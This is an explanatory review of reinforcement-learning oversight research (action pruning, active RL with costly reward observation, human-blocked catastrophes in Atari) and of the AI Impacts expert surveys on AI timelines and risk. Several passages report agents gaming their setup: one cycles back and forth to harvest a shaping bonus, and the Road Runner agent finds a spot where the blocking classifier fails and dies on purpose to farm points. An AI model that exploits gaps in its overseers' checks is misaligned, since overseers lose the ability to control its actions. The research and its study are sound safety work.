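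Reward shaping changes only the reward. If the program adds a bonus whenever the taxi gets closer to its passenger, the agent could drive back and forth to keep collecting it. A known remedy is to give every state a score φ and add γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Any advantage from moving toward a high-scoring state disappears when the agent moves away again, so the best policy stays the same.

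To train an agent in simulation, the program disconnects it from the real environment and supplies states and rewards from a simulator until a person declares the agent ready. None of these methods requires changing the agent, but they don't let the agent send useful queries to the person or let the person tailor advice to what the agent has already learned.

With action pruning, the person might block the best action by mistake. Abel and colleagues give a condition that rules this out. Let Q*(s, a) be the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the person can estimate all these values to within β, and the program blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate for that state. The best action is never blocked, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's is at most β too high.

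Any other action that survives is at most 4β worse than the best. If β is 5 and the highest estimate is 100, the program allows every action estimated at 90 or more. An action estimated at 90 may really be worth 85, and the one estimated at 100 may be worth 105, a gap of 20.

Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one action at a time. An agent that makes a permitted mistake at every step can lose up to 40β if γ is 0.9. The assumption is also demanding, because the person needs a reasonably accurate estimate for every action in every state. The proof applies only to problems small enough to list those states in a table.

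The two experiments used hand-written rules in place of a person. One used Catcher, a simplified version of the video game Pong. The authors added a speed limit for the paddle and a large penalty for breaking it, and a program blocked every action that would exceed the limit. Over 400,000 actions, averaged across 16 trials, the total return of an agent without this protection was about five times worse than that of the same agent with it, although the unprotected agent had almost caught up by the end.

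The other experiment used the taxi problem on a 10 × 10 grid with one passenger. The program blocked attempts to drop the passenger anywhere except at the destination, which greatly reduced the number of states the agent could reach. The learning algorithms Q-learning and R-MAX both earned more reward with this help, and R-MAX effectively solved the problem after a few episodes.

These results suggest that ordinary RL algorithms can cope with an invisible overseer, even though blocked moves make the environment behave oddly. They are weak evidence about human oversight, because a simple rule could identify every bad action in both tests.

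### Paying to see the reward

A person who scores an agent's actions has limited time. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this by penalizing the agent each time it chooses to observe its reward. Salvatier and Jan Leike co-authored the work, which the group had presented at a workshop in 2016.

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each of n rounds, the agent pulls one of K arms, each with its own unknown average reward. In an ordinary bandit problem the agent always sees what it has won. Here it must pay a fixed cost c to look, although rewards it does not see still count. The agent tries to minimize its expected regret:

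Regret = E[Σ (μ* − Rₜ + c × Qₜ)]

μ* is the average reward of the best arm, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent observes that reward and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a known arm always gives a reward of 0.5, and an unknown arm always gives 0.9 or always gives 0.1, with equal odds. Observing the unknown arm's reward once subtracts 2 from the agent's total reward. Without observing it, the agent can expect 0.5 per step from either arm. After observing it, the agent can stay with the unknown arm if that gives 0.9 and otherwise return to the known one, for an average of 0.7 per step. The observation therefore adds 0.2 per later step on average, so it is worthwhile only if more than 10 steps remain.

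Noisy rewards make the decision harder, because a single look rarely changes which arm seems best. An agent that considers only the value of the next look will stop too early. Some common exploration methods never look at all, because they choose actions as if a particular guess about the rewards were true, and an agent that already knows the rewards gains nothing by looking. Exact calculation is possible in principle, but with six arms and 10,000 rounds it would involve roughly 10⁴⁸ states of knowledge.

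In the worst case, regret also grows faster than in an ordinary bandit problem, in proportion to n^(2/3) instead of n^(1/2) after n rounds. Over a million rounds, that means 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors. This happens because observing a reward carries the same penalty however close the arms are, so the agent may incur a large total penalty to tell apart two arms that are almost equally good.

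One feature makes the problem easier. If a look is not worth its cost now, it will not be worth it later, because the agent will know no more and have less time to use the answer. The agent therefore needs only a rule for when to stop looking. The authors propose the mind-changing cost heuristic, which estimates m, the number of looks in a row needed to raise the second-best arm's estimate to the level of the best. The agent keeps looking as long as

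c × m < α × (expected regret from committing to the current best arm now)

where α is an adjustable setting, unrelated to the α in the softmax rule. In the example above, m is 1 and committing immediately loses an average of 0.2 per remaining step. With α = 1, the heuristic gives the same answer as before, to look only if more than 10 steps remain.

Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic over 10,000 rounds, with each look costing 2 or 50. It never quite beat the other algorithms, but its performance held up better when the cost changed. In a six-arm problem, it did slightly better on average than an agent that stopped looking after a preset number of rounds, and its results depended less on the exact setting.

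In an MDP, the agent must also decide in which states to observe the reward. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning the value of that position cannot improve any decision. One test used a corridor that forks near the end, where observing the reward is useful only in the last two states. Methods that estimated the value of information separately for each state did best in this test. In a plain chain of ten states, those methods observed the reward too often, and it worked better to choose a single number of observations for every state and action. When each observation in the chain cost 10, never observing did remarkably well. The environments were tiny, and the paper cautions that the tests are not a rigorous evaluation.

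### Human overseers and later work

Evans and Stuhlmüller soon tried action pruning with real people in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017). The paper built explicitly on the agent-agnostic paper, whose appendix had sketched the method. A person blocks dangerous actions for a while, and a classifier learns to imitate those decisions and then takes over. Salvatier was not an author, but the same Future of Life Institute grant supported this study and both of his RL papers.

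The overseers watched agents play slowed-down versions of three Atari games for about four and a half hours. They had defined certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the catastrophe rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

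An earlier classifier for Road Runner had failed. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level. After 16 million frames, the agent found that the classifier did not block it in the top right corner of the screen, and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained classifier cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

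Agents that received a large negative reward for catastrophic actions, but were not blocked from taking them, kept causing catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, this was probably because the agent gradually forgot how bad the outcome was once it had stopped experiencing it.

Human labor was the larger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend by multiplying the seconds needed per observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. There were only 166 observations per catastrophe because an untrained agent blunders often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, that number rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take 110 days of continuous watching, so a more careful agent can take much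 more human time to supervise. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many hard-to-reach rooms, the estimate was at least a year.

As one remedy, Saunders and colleagues suggest calling on the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar region, and they cite the active RL paper among the relevant techniques. This is difficult because such a system must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe.

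The most direct successor to the active RL paper is *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018). Schulze and Evans imagine a medical trial in which doctors' evaluations cost £5,000 per patient, and ask when another evaluation stops being worth the money. Their algorithm simulates many possible futures, including how the agent would use the information it gained. On 25 random MDPs, the algorithm averaged a return of 60.2. The earlier paper's mind-changing cost heuristic averaged 48.5, below the 55.7 achieved by simply observing each action's reward a fixed number of times.

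The heuristic did so badly with one setting for all problems that Schulze and Evans retuned it for each type. This casts doubt on the earlier finding that the setting matters little. But the comparison is not quite fair to the original heuristic, because Schulze and Evans had replaced the estimate of m with a hand-tuned constant.

Outside this group of collaborators, the influence is harder to trace. Leike also co-authored *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), led by Paul Christiano, which trained agents from people's choices between pairs of short clips. Developers later adapted this method to train chatbots. The 2017 paper cites the active RL paper for the idea of choosing questions by the expected value of the answer, but leaves the idea to future work, so the citation is not evidence that Salvatier's work shaped how the method operates.

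In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) charged the agent for observing the state rather than for observing the reward. Their agent learned about as fast as standard methods and earned more after observation costs. The idea is close to that of Krueger and colleagues, but the similarity alone does not show that one paper led to the other, because medicine and laboratory science, two of the applications Bellinger and colleagues had in mind, already involve paying for measurements.

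## The surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Salvatier and Katja Grace worked with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans to survey machine learning researchers about when they expected AI to surpass people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reported the main results, which they first posted in 2017. AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times since.

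### How the 2016 survey worked

The group emailed 1,634 researchers who had published papers at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, two of the most prestigious in machine learning. Of these, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey took about 12 minutes, and respondents were paid.

Two of the forecasts, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor, concern the far future. HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor exists when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than workers. For HLMI, respondents were instructed to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore roles in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

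Each respondent received a random selection of the questions. Most forecast when HLMI would arrive. A smaller group forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then an occupation they expected to be among the last, and finally forecast full automation of labor. Half the respondents, also chosen at random, gave the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years (40 instead of 50 for HLMI, because of a typo).

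Each respondent also made forecasts for four of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, so each task received between 24 and 52 forecasts. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of deciding to.

Grace (2016) had asked readers of AI Impacts' blog for task ideas that March. The tasks were meant to cover many subfields, range from nearly achievable to very hard, and each stay close to an actual line of research. A 5 km race between a robot and a top runner qualified, but a dance-off did not because it needs too broad a mixture of skills. Readers' ideas seem to have shaped the list. One reader proposed synthesizing speech from a written passage that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor", and the final version of the task uses nearly the same words. Others suggested writing a bestselling novel and working out the laws of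 physics from sensor data, and both have close counterparts among the 32 tasks.

Each respondent's three answers are points on a curve showing the probability that the event has happened by time t. The authors filled in the rest of the curve with a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and can have a long tail. Two numbers, a shape k and a scale s, determine the curve F(t; k, s). The authors chose the pair that minimizes

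Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ; k, s))²

where pᵢ is the probability the respondent attached to time tᵢ. They then averaged everyone's curves year by year. If three researchers' curves give 95%, 45% and 10% for 2061, the combined forecast for 2061 is 50%, although none of the three gave that answer.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 survey and found that some of the fitted curves matched respondents' answers very poorly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually can't pass through three points. One respondent had put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. These errors make little difference to the combined forecast. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean makes a larger difference, but Adamczewski is very unsure which is better.

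AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) credits Grace and Salvatier with running the survey, and Salvatier is second of the paper's five authors. Less is recorded about who did each step. Grace posted the call for tasks and compiled the results page, and Connor Flexman collected demographic data on the researchers. Fitting distributions resembles Salvatier's statistical work, but the paper does not specify who did it.

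### What researchers expected in 2016

The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. For full automation of labor, it gave a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 122. For narrower achievements, the forecast reached 50% in 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing high school essays, 2027 for driving trucks, 2031 for retail sales, 2049 for writing a bestselling book and 2053 for surgery. Respondents expected AI to accomplish 20 of the 32 tasks within ten years.

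Forecasts differed greatly by where researchers had studied as undergraduates. Those from Asian universities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North American universities gave it the same chance within 74 years. Seniority and citation counts did not predict the answers. The regional gap varied by question and almost vanished for truck driving, which both groups expected AI to be able to do in a little over ten years.

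Most respondents were hopeful about HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good long-run outcome and 5% to an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. Respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a very capable AI may pursue its stated goal at the expense of everything its designers left out of that goal. About 70% considered this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field. Nearly half wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, and about one in eight wanted it prioritized less.

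### Inconsistent answers and missing respondents

The 77-year gap between the dates for HLMI and full automation of labor is hard to explain. If machines can do every task better than people, they can presumably do every job, so full automation should come first or at about the same time. Respondents even expected HLMI to arrive before the single occupation of AI researcher was automated. The gap also appears in the raw answers of respondents who gave probabilities for set dates, where the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation of labor.

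Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found the same gap in later surveys and say they do not know the cause. They point out that only the people forecasting full automation had first considered a series of specific jobs. Thinking about a surgeon, and then about the last job to be automated, may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. They also note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. That difference seems too small to explain a gap of most of a century.

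Neither date is the single expert forecast, although Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had received far more coverage. Adamczewski combines the answers to both questions in the 2023 survey and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This prevents people from quoting only the date they prefer, but the underlying answers are still inconsistent.

The results also depended on whether respondents were asked for years or probabilities. The median respondent who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 40 years away. Respondents who instead gave the chance of HLMI within 40 years had a median of 30%, which implies a later date. The authors averaged the two because they knew of no good evidence about which form is more accurate. But when Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checked ten of the task forecasts, asking for probabilities gave a later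 forecast for only five, the same one for three and an earlier one for two.

Nearly four in five of the invited researchers did not respond, and they may have held different views. To limit this problem, Grace and colleagues left the survey's subject out of the invitation. They also looked up a random sample of 399 nonrespondents and describe the differences as small. That is a little generous, since the nonrespondents had on average 65% more citations and two and a half more years in the field. These differences probably matter little for the HLMI date, because neither citations nor years in the field predicted people's answers, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences they did not measure.

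*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises a related worry that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. Comparing respondents with nonrespondents cannot detect this, because both groups are AI researchers. The authors cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh in which the median HLMI date was 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, close to the 2057 from the most comparable question in their own survey. But those experts had also chosen to work on AI or robotics.

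### The forecasts against events

Building AI systems and predicting their progress are different skills. "When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?" raises this problem, citing Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts predicted events less accurately than simple extrapolation did. It also gives some reasons for optimism, since progress in many technologies follows fairly regular trends and combining many people's forecasts usually improves them. It presents the near-term tasks as a future test of the experts' accuracy.

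Levermore ran an early version of that test in February 2023 and judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 tasks, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Making every forecast 1.5 times later or earlier would have worsened the score. However, someone who knew only that about ten tasks would succeed, and gave all 32 a 31% chance, would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers therefore judged the overall pace well, but the score is weaker evidence that they knew which tasks would come first. Levermore's method also rounded most forecasts down, which probably made them look somewhat worse than they were.

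Whether a task has been achieved can depend on its exact wording. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II in 2019, but the task required playing from a video of the screen, whereas AlphaStar received its information through a special interface. The table uses the full descriptions in AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* and Levermore's judgments for early 2023.

| Task, shortened | 50% date forecast in 2016 | Result against the full wording |
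|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Late: not met by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a store employee | 2022 | Late: not met by February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 2024 | Early: met by February 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Not met by February 2023, almost certainly met since |
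| Write a history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | Not met by February 2023, very probably met since |
| Routinely and autonomously prove publishable theorems, and choose which to prove | 2059 | Proofs decades early, choice of theorems not settled by the example below |

The translation task is to match a person who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translating, for most kinds of text and most popular languages. Current language models are well beyond that for the major languages, so the forecast of 2024 was probably about right. The essay task is less clear because of its second condition. In 2016, plagiarism detectors looked for copied passages, which a model's essay seldom contains. Schools now also use software meant to detect AI writing, and an essay it flags could still meet the task as worded.

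The researchers' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the result in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). The result implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximation methods is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The proof far exceeds what a top journal would require, and it came 33 years before the forecast date.

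The proof still does not satisfy the whole task, because the system was meant to generate its own theorems and Subhash Khot had posed this conjecture in 2002. One proof would not show that AI can do such work routinely either, but *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results that day. About 70% of the early-career mathematicians surveyed for that paper, almost all before the release, said their chances of staying in academic mathematics had recently fallen. Even so, a job involves more than its central task, and AI Impacts warns against comparing the AI researchers' survey date for mathematical research with its date for replacing AI researchers.

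Levermore had already found that progress was faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics. More recent expert forecasts have also been too low on coding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming benchmark in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of the benchmark's problems.

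Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Short-term accuracy may therefore reveal little about long-term accuracy, since both groups could be right about next year's benchmarks and still disagree by decades about HLMI.

In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace writes that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates. Respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be fairly inaccurate. Grace argues that researchers are still worth asking because policymakers already act on guesses about AI, often unstated ones, and because the answers disprove the claim that nobody working in AI worries about catastrophe. The second reason is stronger because it depends only on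 what researchers believe.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 with almost identical questions. In October 2023 it expanded the survey from two publication venues to six and wrote to about 20,000 authors, of whom 2,778 responded, roughly 15%. The questions covered 39 tasks, with around 250 forecasts for each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* covers both surveys. Salvatier is listed seventh of nine authors, with the affiliation "Independent", and is not one of the five marked as equal contributors. Jan Brauner, who led the COVID-19 study, is another co-author.

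| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labor | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for AI safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The 2136 is the later paper's figure. Adding the original 122 years to 2016 gives 2138.

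The HLMI date moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then came forward by 13 years in the next survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT. The wider pool of respondents probably does not explain the change, since respondents from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Forecasts for the 32 repeated tasks came forward by only one year on average. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates, even though HLMI had an earlier one. Respondents do not seem to have based their long-range dates on their views about particular tasks.

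The median estimate of a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome drew the most attention. The mean was 9%, down from 14% in 2022, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Each respondent also answered one of three more direct questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Depending on the wording, the median was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

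The coverage prompted a critical article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. A common suspicion is that worried researchers were more likely to take part. Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. This makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result, but many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question.

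People may also write 5% when they mean something much smaller. In one study, respondents who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Grace answers that someone thinking of a tiny number would more naturally write 0% or 1%, and that nobody seems to have replicated the effect. The reply is reasonable, but a difference that large is still a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of a similar population, found a median of 2% for the extremely bad outcome.

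Grace also concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a separate survey in which researchers stated their concerns in their own words. Existential risk was not among the ten most common concerns, and only 3% worried about it most. The two findings are compatible, because someone can see a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about misinformation. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A majority also thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

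AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in June 2026 its FAQ still described the results as "coming soon". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace and 39% a faster one. Opinion may well have shifted since, but the two results do not measure the size of any change, because preferring a slower pace is milder than favoring a policy of slowing down or stopping.
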